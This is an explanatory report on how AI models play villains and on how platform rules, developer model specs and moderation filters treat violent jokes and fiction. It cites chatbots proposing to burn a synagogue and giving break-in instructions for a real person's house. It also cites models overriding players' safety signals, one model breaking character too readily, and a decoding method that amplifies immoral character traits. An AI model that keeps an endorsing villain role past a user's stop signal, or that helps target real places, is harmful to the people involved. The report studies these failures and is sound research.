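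Their own figures make this less convincing. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons. Grok 4 Fast, made by the company that wrote Bad Rudi, had the same drop with reasoning on. Developers also have no reason to train models out of loyalty, yet the judge penalised loyal villains (3.74) more than cruel ones (3.33), and even loyal paragons averaged 3.43.

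The scoring formula could explain some of the decline because it includes a bonus for length. Three extra turns add 0.45 points, slightly more than the drop between flawed heroes and egoists. Heroes may talk more than egoists do, and Yi and colleagues don't report the number of turns at each level. In Claude's scene, Maeve lost 8 points, 5 of them for one lapse, which leaves her with 0.5 before the length bonus. She would need about 14 turns to reach the average villain's score. Yi and colleagues also don't compare the judge's scores with human ratings, so the judge may have marked characters down for being unpleasant.

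Models may also lack practice, since villains are rare in the training data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and raised the villains' share from zero to half. The model's role-play scores improved steadily, including those for style and knowledge of the character. This supports the practice explanation, but scores on tests about offensiveness and bias also fell. The model may have learned to act from the villains' lines, lost some of its safety training, or both.

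A character's fame may also affect how well models play it. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models played fictional characters less consistently when researchers hid the characters' names, which suggests that the models relied partly on what they remembered about those characters. If heroes are better known than villains, models would score lower on villains.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, separated several of these influences. They wrote profiles in a common format for 109 characters from films, dramas and animations and for 102 newly invented ones, about half of them immoral. Five open models then played the characters in interviews and in longer scenes with three characters. Fame made little difference, perhaps because every profile was detailed, but all five models played immoral characters worse.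 In the longer scenes, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 44.8 points when at most one of the three characters was immoral and 35.6 when two or three were.

To test whether morality caused the gap, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones and immoral profiles as moral ones. For the largest Qwen model, making moral profiles immoral lowered the score by 22.2 points, while making immoral profiles moral raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting itself probably lowers scores somewhat. If it lowers them equally in both directions, the change in morality accounts for about 13 points. Changing only a moral character's goals lowered Qwen's score by 12 points and DeepSeek's by nearly 15.

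The most direct evidence on safety training comes from OLMo 3.1, whose developer published versions from different stages of training. Jun and colleagues compared the versions from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The fidelity score measures how closely the model followed the profile, and the overall score also covers how human the characters seemed and how good the story was.

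| OLMo 3.1 in the longer scenes | Moral | Immoral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| Fidelity, after | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Overall, before | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Overall, after | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 |

(The paper prints the first overall gap as 4.53, but its own averages give 4.33.) Preference training roughly halved the model's fidelity to immoral profiles and left its fidelity to moral ones almost unchanged. This is good evidence that such training makes models worse at playing villains, at least in one family of models. It is probably not the only cause, because more than half of the overall gap existed before it. Some of that earlier gap could still come from safety training, since OLMo had already learned to behave as an assistant. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder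 to write about even without such training.

Length and judge bias are less of a problem here. The scenes ran for 18 turns, and the scoring method corrects for length. Three people rated a sample of the performances, and they too scored the moral characters higher, by 3.19 to 2.69 out of 5 for a Qwen model and by 3.63 to 3.39 for Mistral Small. Each performance had only one human rater, so these figures are rough.

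Models were fairly good at reproducing an immoral character's general personality traits, such as being outgoing, and worst at reproducing its goals and moral outlook.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the leading models tested on Moral RolePlay. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the 2025 models in the version of their paper published in July, and cautioned that results from mainly English literary scenes may not carry over to games.

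*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested how several models play a game villain. The system prompt told each model to stay menacing and in character, but also to respect the safety signals players use to show that a scene has gone too far. GPT-5-mini played the user in 240 conversations with each model. Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, overrode the signals in 62 percent of conversations, and Qwen3 32B did so in 58 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem and broke character in 73 percent.

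The software searched for users who would cause failures, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary play. Claude failed most often when players used controls outside the story or stepped out of the scene themselves, so some of its failures look forgivable. The other models' failure is more serious, because a villain who keeps going after the player has tried to stop is continuing a game the player no longer accepts. If the villain's lines concern a real person or building, the fiction does little to excuse them.

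Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the most reluctant of 17 models to put a role's values above ordinary ethics in *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested the models' choices rather than their acting. *RoleCDE* gave the models roles and nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the role's values conflicted with moral ones. Claude chose the role's side 12.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent for GPT-4.1. This is weak evidence of bad acting, because many of the roles are ordinary jobs, and GPT-4o invented values for them that were meant to clash with ethics. A trade compliance officer who reports a violation despite the consequences is behaving much as one would expect.

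### Better villains and their risks

Training a model on villains' dialogue may help it play them, but can also make it less safe in general. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) found that training models for particular roles made them less safe, especially when the roles were villainous. It proposes using the character's traits to decide which training examples count as harmful, so that the model can learn a role without learning all of the character's harmful behavior. The researchers tested this method only on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

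Tang and colleagues try to make models cautious only when necessary. Their example is the Joker, who could safely discuss his philosophy but might also explain how to make a bomb. Their model first estimates the risk of the character and request together, then gives more weight to safety if the risk is high and to the performance if it is low. This improved its safety scores with little loss in role-play. But the safety test used multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a model playing the Joker would praise a real bombing.

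Jun and colleagues' method needs no further training. At each step, the model makes two predictions, one from the full character profile and one from a copy without the immoral entries. The method then favours words that the immoral entries make more likely:

adjusted score = *f* + α(*f* − *s*)

Here *f* and *s* are the logarithms of a word's probability under the full and sanitised profiles, and α sets the strength of the effect. Jun and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose Maeve's next word could be "flatter" or "explain". "Flatter" has a probability of 0.2 under the full profile and 0.05 under the sanitised one, while "explain" has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. When α is 1, each word's new weight is the square of its full-profile probability divided by its sanitised-profile probability, which gives 0.8 for "flatter" and 0.32 for "explain". If these were the only two options, the probability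 of "flatter" would rise from 33 to 71 percent.

In the longer scenes, this raised fidelity to immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 points in Qwen3 8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small, with little or no loss for moral characters. A judge that preferred nice characters would have lowered the immoral characters' scores, so the result is also evidence against judge bias. Telling Qwen to stay in character worked less well, raising the overall score for immoral characters by less than a point and lowering the score for moral ones by about 1.5 points.

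Jun and colleagues then had a moderation model, Llama Guard 4, check every line for unsafe content. The share of immoral characters' lines it flagged rose from 0.30 to 0.69 percent in Qwen and from 0.22 to 0.50 percent in Mistral. Jun and colleagues call the increase marginal and conclude that the method brings out fictional traits, not usable harmful content. The rates stayed low but more than doubled. The check did not measure endorsement separately, and the characters were talking to each other, with no user who might have a real target.

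Jun and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that someone could steer an immoral character towards harmful ends, and they expect that risk to grow as the character becomes more faithful. They also warn that checking one line at a time misses persuasion that builds up over a long conversation, or a gradual change in what seems normal. A villain who has become better at deceit could influence a user in this way without writing a line that Llama Guard would flag.

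## What platform rules and model guidelines say about satire and fiction

Two sets of company rules can apply to a violent line from an AI character. AI developers set rules for what their models may write during the conversation. If the user later shares the conversation on a social platform such as Facebook or YouTube, that platform's rules for posts also apply. The platforms have had longer to decide how to treat jokes and fiction, and an outside body has publicly reviewed some of Meta's hardest decisions.

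### Where Meta's satire exception stops

Meta's *Community Standards* apply to all types of content on its services, including AI-generated content. The satire exception is in the *Hateful conduct* standard, which covers attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Meta allows satirical content that would otherwise break this standard, but only if the poster satirises the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else, in order to mock or criticise them. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* would be allowed because Swift attributes the scheme to a narrator he is mocking.

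The satire exception doesn't cover most jokes about violence. Meta refers serious or specific threats and calls for violence to a separate standard, *Violence and incitement*, whose August 2026 version has no such exception. Bad Rudi's proposal to burn a synagogue involves religion, but as a call for violence it would still fall under that standard. A joke about burning town-hall clerks would not count as hateful conduct, since Meta protects occupation only when it is combined with a characteristic such as race or religion.

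Meta judges violent speech by how seriously it is meant. It acknowledges that people often threaten or call for violence in "non-serious and casual ways", and it tries to use language and context to distinguish these remarks from credible threats. By default, it also treats some hostile wishes as not credible, such as the hope that someone will kill the terrorists.

The detailed list of banned content is stricter than this introduction suggests. Meta says it removes threats of violence that could lead to death, without requiring that they be credible. For threats of serious injury, it requires credibility only when the target is a public figure or a group without a shared protected characteristic. If a woman posts that she will murder her brother for eating the last biscuit, a reviewer guided by the introduction would leave the post up, while one who read the list literally would remove it.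 Most reviewers presumably leave it up out of common sense, not because a clause about jokes permits it.

A reference to fiction can count against the person who posts it. Meta removes veiled threats when it finds both a threatening signal and a contextual one. The threatening signal can be a reference to a violent incident in history or fiction, and the contextual signal can be a report from the target. Suppose a man in a dispute with his neighbour posts a still of a burning house from a well-known film, and the neighbour reports it. Meta could remove the post, because the man is using a fictional scene to say something about a real house.

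Meta treats instructions separately, removing directions for making or using explosives unless the context shows a non-violent purpose, such as fireworks, fishing or a commercial video game. A villain's speech that included a working recipe for explosives would probably fail this test, because the recipe's purpose within the story is violent even though the story itself has an innocent purpose.

### YouTube and the place where context appears

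YouTube treats satire as part of a broader exception for content with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. Reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, then whether it has enough context to stay up anyway. That context can include satire, condemnation or opposing views. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* forbid content that encourages others to commit violent acts, but allow the same exception.

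For hate speech and graphic violence, YouTube also requires uploaders to put the context in the video's images or audio, because people may watch the video on another site without its title and description. Context in the comments, the tags or the channel's description may not count.

This approach would transfer well to AI characters, because a system prompt that describes the goose as a harmless comic is even harder for a viewer to find than a channel description. If a user uploads a clip of the goose proposing arson, a reviewer following YouTube's approach would look for signs of the joke in the clip itself. The slow clock is such a sign in the Puddlewick version, but a clip containing only "let's burn down the town hall" has none, even if the designer intended a joke.

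YouTube's examples also show that some kinds of framing do little to excuse violent or dangerous content. Footage of fatal injuries is more likely to stay up if production credits identify it as drama, and less likely if an average viewer couldn't tell that it was. Laughing emoji over footage of a robbery victim's injuries make an exception less likely. A "don't try this at home" warning may not be enough unless the uploader also explains the danger. By that standard, Grok's closing remark that its instructions for breaking into Will Stancil's house were fantasy would have done little to excuse them.

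Some material on YouTube may not qualify for an exception even with plenty of context, such as instructions for building a bomb meant to injure people or private information like a home address. YouTube thus treats material that could help someone do harm differently from material that only expresses an attitude.

### A sweating cartoon and two buttons

Meta set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about individual posts. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on those posts but can reject its wider recommendations. In the 2021 case *"Two buttons" meme*, the Board had to decide whether a joke about genocide was satire.

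On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a meme in which a sweating cartoon figure cannot decide which of two buttons to press. The user had replaced the figure's face with the Turkish flag. One button was labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

Two moderators reviewed the comment and disagreed about which rule it broke. Facebook first removed it as cruel and insensitive, then decided on appeal that it was hate speech. It did not tell the user that the reason had changed. Facebook argued that the sweating figure could be endorsing the two statements as easily as condemning them.

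Facebook dropped a general exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020, and told the Oversight Board that it could not define what people find funny in a way it could enforce at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity meant to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions, but its public rules at the time did not include this exception. In its *Oversight Board Selects Case on a Comment Related to the Armenian People* (2021), Facebook went further and said that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire".

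A majority of the Board thought the user's intention was clear and ordered Facebook to restore the comment. People normally use the two-buttons cartoon to expose a contradiction, in this case between denying the killings and justifying them. The flag showed whom the user was accusing, and the Turkish government's official position made the accusation recognisable. The user had also added a thinking-face emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The majority saw no need for the user to state that intention explicitly, because satire loses much of its effect if its maker has to explain it.

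The minority thought the user might agree with the statements and had not properly explained the joke. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous but thought its target should be clear, and here the target could have been either the Turkish government or the Armenians.

The majority's reading seems better, because someone who held both views would have little reason to draw himself sweating over the conflict between them. But the minority's test is a good one for AI characters, whose jokes, like Grok's "MechaHitler", often have no clear target.

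The Board recommended that Facebook publish the satire exception, give moderators the time and local expertise to assess satire, and let users say in an appeal that an exception applies. Meta's *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people* lists the first recommendation as "implementing fully", and the exception now appears in the public text. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* links the company's later work on appeals to this case.

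### The rats of Knin

A cartoon posed the opposite problem in December 2021, when a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* with a new voiceover and the town renamed Knin. The rats want a "pure rat country" and persecute the townspeople until a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads the rats away and herds them into a tractor. They disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after.

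The cartoon never mentions Serbs, so its hostility is an example of implicit harm, which viewers must infer. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) explains that Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory until Croatian forces retook it in 1995, in an operation that reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people have used tractors to taunt them since. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb war song, and the rats sing about a Serbian resistance leader.

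Viewers understood the cartoon's meaning and reported it 397 times, mostly for hate speech. It had more than 380,000 views. Yet about 40 reviews by Croatian speakers found no violation, and none of the reviewers passed it to a specialist team. Meta had told its reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their decisions would be consistent. The decisions were consistent, but the reviewers all made the same mistake. After the Board took an interest, Meta decided that the post violated the spirit of the hate speech policy, and later that it had also violated the letter.

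The Board agreed that the post was hate speech and also found that it contained a violent threat, which Meta denied. Meta argued that expulsion without violence is not a threat of violence, and that the link between the rats and the real displacement would have to be more overt. The Board answered that forcing people from their homes is violence, and that a metaphor can convey a threat as effectively as a direct statement. The tractor refers to a real event, unlike the magic flute that drives out the rats in the story.

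The two decisions drew on similar kinds of evidence, with opposite results:

| Evidence | "Two Buttons" | Knin cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A meme that normally exposes contradictions | A folk tale about ridding a town of vermin |
| Symbols | Turkish flag, sweating face, thinking-face emoji | Place names, songs, tractor |
| Political background | Turkey's official position on the genocide | The 1995 operation and continuing attacks on Serbs |
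| Audience | A public comment sent to the Board | Comments under the post and user reports |
| Poster's account | The user wanted to point out an irony | An administrator claimed only a business connection to the page |
| Poster's reputation | Not used | Experts described the page as known for anti-Serb views |

In both cases, the Board worked out the purpose mainly from public facts that the audience could be expected to know, and did not need a confession. In the Knin case, someone else had made the cartoon video, so the Board was judging the purpose of the person who reposted it.

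### Judging humour by its effects

Looking for intent may be the wrong approach. Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023), in *Humour as an online safety issue*, argue that jokes about historically marginalised groups can do harm regardless of what the joker meant or whether a particular target feels hurt. They see this harm as cumulative, since one joke changes little but a steady supply can undermine a group's confidence that others regard its members as equals. They call such jokes "legal but harmful", a phrase from an early draft of Britain's Online Safety Bill.

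They compared the policies of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok and found Facebook's the most thorough on humour. All four companies gave satire and parody special protection in various places, but none gave a substantive definition of either or explained how it treated ironic hate speech. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues think that the companies keep their policies vague on purpose, to leave room for interpretation, and that this adds to the ambiguity of something already ambiguous. Moderators can then make both kinds of mistake, removing critical or harmless humour and leaving up jokes that spread hatred. (Facebook funded the research through a competitive grant.)

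Critics of the British proposal replied that rules against lawful speech encourage censorship of legitimate expression, and the government withdrew the provisions. In the "Two Buttons" case, the Oversight Board made the related argument that protecting people from offence is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, and that political speech, including cartoons, deserves particularly strong protection. It also said that rules must be clear and public enough for people to know in advance what they may say.

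This last point is the hardest for Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues to answer. Teaching thousands of moderators to estimate whether a joke weakens a group's standing in society is much harder than teaching them that a tractor alludes to an expulsion, and users could hardly predict the moderators' decisions. But the censorship objection has less force against the milder measures these researchers suggest, such as educational material about humour and harm, than it would against mass removal.

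Their proposal also leaves out much violent humour, because they deliberately limit it to marginalised groups and set aside other potentially harmful jokes, including those about suicide. Council officials are not a marginalised group, so a character's joke about burning them alive would fall outside the proposal, as it falls outside Meta's hateful conduct standard. But judging a line by its effect on the audience may suit chatbots better than social media, and the developers' rules help explain why.

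### What developers allow in fiction

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company wants its models to use good judgement where their instructions don't settle a question, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

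OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it wanted to let people create with its models "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping safeguards against real harm. That year's versions of the Model Spec let models describe gore where a creative context made it appropriate, but barred them from producing calls to violence or propaganda for violent extremism.

Whether a persona can override such a rule depends on who wrote the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule. OpenAI writes both the root-level and system-level rules. When an outside company builds a character on an OpenAI model, the system prompt it writes has only developer-level authority. The company can make the goose rude, loud and obsessed with fire, and order it never to break character, but the model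 should disregard that order if staying in character would violate a root-level rule.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec partly as a target for how its models should behave and partly as a description of what they already do. The experiments with role-play wrappers show how large the gap between intended and actual behavior can be in open models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also describes other layers of protection, including usage policies for customers and monitoring of their activity.

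Anthropic's equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, in the version published in January 2026 allows companies that build on its Claude models to give Claude a different name and personality, but not to use the persona to remove its core principles. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, who can play many parts without acquiring their values. Like Searle's account of fiction, the constitution distinguishes sincere assertions from pretended ones. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude does not lie when it speaks as a murderer in a role-play that the user has set up.

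Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no general ban on dark fiction. Under it, Claude should weigh the value of creative work, such as a realistic portrayal of a crime, against the chance that someone will use the information in it to do harm. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to incite violence. A crime writer and an arsonist could ask for the same scene, and telling them apart depends largely on how well Claude judges the rest of the conversation.

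xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood in January 2025, was shorter and more general. It forbade users to critically harm people, to promote doing so, or to get round the company's safeguards. This is an awkward fit for Bad Rudi, because the policy governs customers and xAI wrote the panda itself. If anyone promoted harm in the synagogue exchange, it was the company's own character and not Silberling.

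Most people who design characters on Character.AI also use them, and the company's guidelines apply to them in both roles. They may create villains but not content that promotes terrorism or violent extremism. The company has also displayed a notice in chats saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. On Walton's account of fiction, the notice helps to establish what the character is for, but it cannot ensure that a distressed teenager who reads Gojo Satoru's advice about a politician is still playing make-believe.

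### When a character should step out

Developers have written rules for when a model should break character, much as a human actor would stop the play on seeing smoke in the theatre. They tie these rules to different warning signs, however.

OpenAI's rules are strictest for teenagers. Since December 2025, it has wanted its models to refuse violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. When there are signs of a credible risk, the model should offer safer alternatives and encourage the user to involve parents or other trusted adults. This could rule out even the goose's adventure with its henchmen if the user is 14 and the scene is immersive enough, though OpenAI's summary of the rule doesn't define "immersive". Many parents would find such a refusal excessive.

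In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on signs of delusion and mania that applies to users of any age. The model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or could do harm. When Chail asked Sarai whether he was delusional, a model that followed this guidance could have taken his worry seriously without reassuring him that he was well. The same update added a section on users' ties to the wider world, which discourages language that isolates people or makes them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This section covers users who regard the assistant as a companion, and the designer of a romantic persona cannot switch it off because it is set at root level.

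Anthropic's constitution lists a few things Claude should do whatever a customer's instructions say. Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Because the first rule covers only sincere questions, Claude can stay in character when a user has asked it to play a human and then questions it as part of the game. Claude must also notice when a question has stopped being part of the game, which would have been difficult with a user as confused as Chail.

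None of these rules specifically covers a character that has begun to approve of real violence. The closest are the rules on risk to life, which would apply once the user had named a victim or a building. Before that, a model has to judge whether the scene has begun to refer to something in the real world.

### The town hall under each set of rules

The goose's four versions of "let's burn down the town hall" show where the rules agree. The table assumes an adult user and, for the platforms, that the user has posted enough of the conversation to make the setting clear. The table's entries are interpretations of the written rules, which a company might enforce differently.

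| Rules | Villain in an adventure | Slow clock in Puddlewick | User with a grudge | Toast to a real arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Probably allowed | Allowed as non-serious | Barred, unless the user posts it to condemn it | No clear answer |
| YouTube | Allowed if the video shows that it is a story | Allowed | Barred, unless the video condemns it | No clear answer |
| OpenAI | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | No clear answer, unless the arson served an extremist cause |
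| Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Probably barred |
| xAI | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Barred | No clear answer |
| Character.AI | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred | No clear answer, unless the arson was terrorism |

The rules agree on the first three versions but mostly don't settle whether the toast is allowed. Meta defines threats as expressing an intention, an aspiration or a call for violence. Cheering for a past attack is none of these, although the words "let's burn down the town hall" would be a call if the goose meant them as one. Meta bans glorifying violence between intimate partners and so-called honour violence, but its violence standard has no similar rule about arson. xAI's policy focuses on harm to human life, so the answer might depend on whether the building was empty.

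Anthropic comes closest to a clear answer because its constitution requires Claude to keep its own values while playing a character. If a goose character played by Claude admires a real arsonist, its enthusiasm extends beyond the story. A customer could still object that the goose has admired arson from the start and that nobody would mistake its praise for Claude's opinion.

These rules cover endorsement of violence less well than incitement or operational help. The gap is understandable, because companies wrote most of the rules to prevent future violence, and praise for a past attack doesn't directly threaten anyone. But a character designed to be outrageous could praise a different arsonist every day, and several of the rules would not clearly prohibit it.

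### Whose purpose counts

The exceptions in Meta's cells for the user with a grudge depend on how the user presents the goose's line. Suppose the user posts a screenshot of it with the comment "look what this app told me to do". The post can stay, because Meta allows people to share threats in order to condemn them or raise awareness. If the comment is "the goose gets it", the post should go. Both answers are sensible, but they don't settle whether the goose should have written the line.

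Platform rules are written for posts by a person whose purpose reviewers can infer from the content and its setting. A character's line has at least two parties behind it, and their purposes may differ. In the synagogue exchange, xAI wanted outrageous comedy and Silberling wanted to find out how far the panda would go. Neither wanted anyone to burn a synagogue, and whether the model wanted anything is disputed. A reviewer who considered only the purposes of the people involved would find the line innocent, but the panda could make the same proposal to the next user who mentioned a synagogue, whatever that user's purpose.

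Meta's satire exception fails in a similar way. It protects a poster who attributes offensive content to someone else in order to mock it. An AI character's lines are always attributed to the character, so attribution doesn't help show that they are satire. That depends on the mockery, which can come from the designer, the user or neither. A designer might write an extremist character to ridicule extremists, while a lonely user might see the same character as a friend who understands him.

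Much of the Oversight Board's evidence, such as readers' comments and reports from 397 people, is also missing when the goose makes a remark in a private chat. The persona's description shows what the designer intended, but the designer wrote it before the conversation, without knowing about the town hall on this user's high street.

A model has an advantage over the moderators in the Knin case because it has the whole conversation, while they saw only a finished video and had to guess at its context. For the user with a grudge, the best evidence available is the hour of complaints about a planning decision, and it is evidence more about the user, who is the listener, than about the speaker. Judging speech by its likely effect has an advantage over searching for intent here, because a model can, without determining who is speaking through the goose, detect that the user has named a real building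 and wants the people in it punished.

A model can also ask the user what they mean, which a moderator can't. "Are we still talking about Puddlewick?" takes one line and can be asked in the goose's own voice. If the user says yes, the story goes on. The free-expression objection to removing posts hardly applies to asking a question. A model that asks too often would be tiresome, though, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its villain character in most of the *RoleFUZZER* conversations, which suggests that the right balance is hard to find.

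A character's ability to leave its role is the only safeguard that operates while it and the user are writing a scene together, because the designer cannot see the conversation and the user may be in no state to judge it. A designer who orders the character never to leave its role disables that safeguard.

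## How automated filters judge violent jokes and stories

A separate program, called a moderation classifier, may check an AI character's lines even if the character never leaves its role. It labels messages as allowed or not allowed under a written policy, and the app can then block a line, warn the user or pass the conversation to a person. The classifier can stop a line that the model should have declined to write, but it often has less information than the model did.

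### What a filter receives and returns

Whoever runs a filter decides how much of the conversation it receives. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a user's message, a chatbot's reply or both, and returns a category such as "Threats and Intimidation", "Violent Terrorist Activities" or "Safe". Other filters can take the whole chat, and a company could add the character's description.

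A filter that receives only "let's burn down the town hall" cannot identify which of the goose's four settings the line came from. The user's last message might be enough in the Puddlewick case, but the filter would need much more of the conversation in the case of the user with a grudge. The character's description would confirm that the goose is a comic figure, but it is the same in all four settings, so a filter that relied on it could allow the toast along with the joke.

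Missing context can also make a dangerous line look harmless. A filter that received Sarai's reassurance to Chail without his question would probably not have flagged it as violent.

AutoMod, a widely used filter that screens chat on the streaming site Twitch, seems to judge each message without considering the rest of the conversation. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that changing the order of the messages never changed AutoMod's decisions. The filter also relied heavily on profanity to decide what to block. Of the hateful messages it missed, 89.8 percent contained no profanity, while on one dataset nearly 73 percent of the harmless messages it blocked contained some. A filter like this would keep blocking Bad Rudi, which swears even in its harmless lines, and would allow a politely worded toast to an arsonist.

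Longer inputs don't reliably solve the problem. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ran the same filters on users' requests alone and on conversations, using material from the legal profession. On one dataset, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 22.0 percent of the violations in requests and 28.0 percent in conversations. On another, its success rate fell from 44.1 percent with requests to 29.4 percent with conversations. A reply can make a request's purpose clearer, but it also adds harmless text for the filter to process.

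A filter that returns only "unsafe" doesn't distinguish the goose's toast from its line to the aggrieved user. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, has a more detailed violence policy that separates threats, incitement or glorification, and graphic description. The toast would count as glorification, which covers praise for violent acts and the people who commit them. But a villain's vivid account of a fire could break the rule on graphic description, even though it only depicts violence. The policy makes allowances for news, history and education under these headings but doesn't mention fiction.

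### Filters that read the rules

Developers have traditionally built a classifier by labelling thousands of examples under a policy and training a model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is not trained on the text of the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If most of the examples that mention arson are unsafe, it may learn to treat all mentions of arson as unsafe, and a company that wants to allow arson in stories has to retrain it.

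OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy along with each message or chat. They reason about how the policy applies and return a decision, which can include the rule broken and a short explanation. A company using the models can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph of the policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short borderline examples. A policy for the goose could prohibit content that "presents an attack on a real person or place as good or deserved" and allow content in which "a character favours violence against an invented target". The slow clock and the toast would make good examples. The guide advises against words like "generally" and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

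The guide's sample policy, on spam, also gives each message two labels, one for whether the text contains spam and one for whether the user is asking for it. By analogy, "write me a speech in praise of the arsonist" would be labeled only as a request, and the finished speech would be labeled as containing the praise. OpenAI calls the content label "Depiction", but it means only that the banned material is present, so it would not distinguish a villain's enthusiasm from a sincere endorsement.

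The label can also depend on the audience. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, including one on romantic or violent role-play. An app could apply that policy only to teenagers' accounts, so the same line in an adventure would get different labels for a 14-year-old and an adult.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy, and that asking the model to apply several policies at once lowers its accuracy a little. The reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning by its internal version of the model used as much as 16 percent of all computing. To reduce this computing, the company runs small, fast classifiers first in some areas and sends only the relevant messages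 to the slower model.

These filters score fairly well on public tests. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores for the larger model of 82.9 percent on a moderation test from 2022 and 79.3 percent on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found. But a single score cannot show whether a filter applied the rule it was given or just reacted to unpleasant content.

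### Harsh words, approval and help

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four general-purpose models three policies and asked about one at a time. The wording policy forbids harmful expressions that are severe, repeated or dominant. The approval policy forbids authors from endorsing or encouraging harmful behaviour in the real world, so it covers what this report calls endorsement and incitement. The third policy forbids practical guidance, or operational help.

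No existing dataset has separate labels for all three, so Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, score each message from 0 to 10 on six features and calculated the labels from the scores. For approval, the relevant features are how far the message concerns harm (*H*), how strongly its author approves (*A*) and how far the author criticises or neutrally reports the subject (*N*). A message breaks the approval policy if

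*H* > 3, *A* > 3 and *A* − *N* > 2

Suppose the goose's toast scores 8 for harm, 9 for approval and 0 for neutrality. These scores meet all three thresholds, so the toast is labeled unsafe. A newsreader character's report on the same fire might score 8 for harm, 0 for approval and 9 for neutrality, so it would be labeled safe.

The villain's line in the adventure could easily get the same scores as the toast, because none of the formula's six features records whether the target is real. GPT-4.1 might give the line a lower approval score if it distinguished the villain from the author, but the instructions don't ask it to. The tested models, by contrast, were told to look for approval of real-world behaviour. A model that correctly found no such approval in the villain's line could therefore lose a point.

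Most of the test messages were ordinary comments and requests, where this matters less. The table shows what percentage of the messages labelled as approving of harm each model detected.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 30 | 80 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 38 | 90 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 67 | 84 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 | 67 | 84 | 87 |

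GPT-5.2 found only a third of the approving messages in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, but 91 percent of its decisions were correct. Approving messages were rare, so a model could miss most of them and still score well. The older Llama and Qwen models found more, but Qwen also flagged many harmless comments, and only 75 percent of its decisions were correct.

The comments the models missed tended to express hostility without an open threat. The models also flagged mild, joking or quoted language that the policy allowed. A filter with both faults would be badly suited to comic characters, who are often rude without meaning harm and may praise an attack in clean language.

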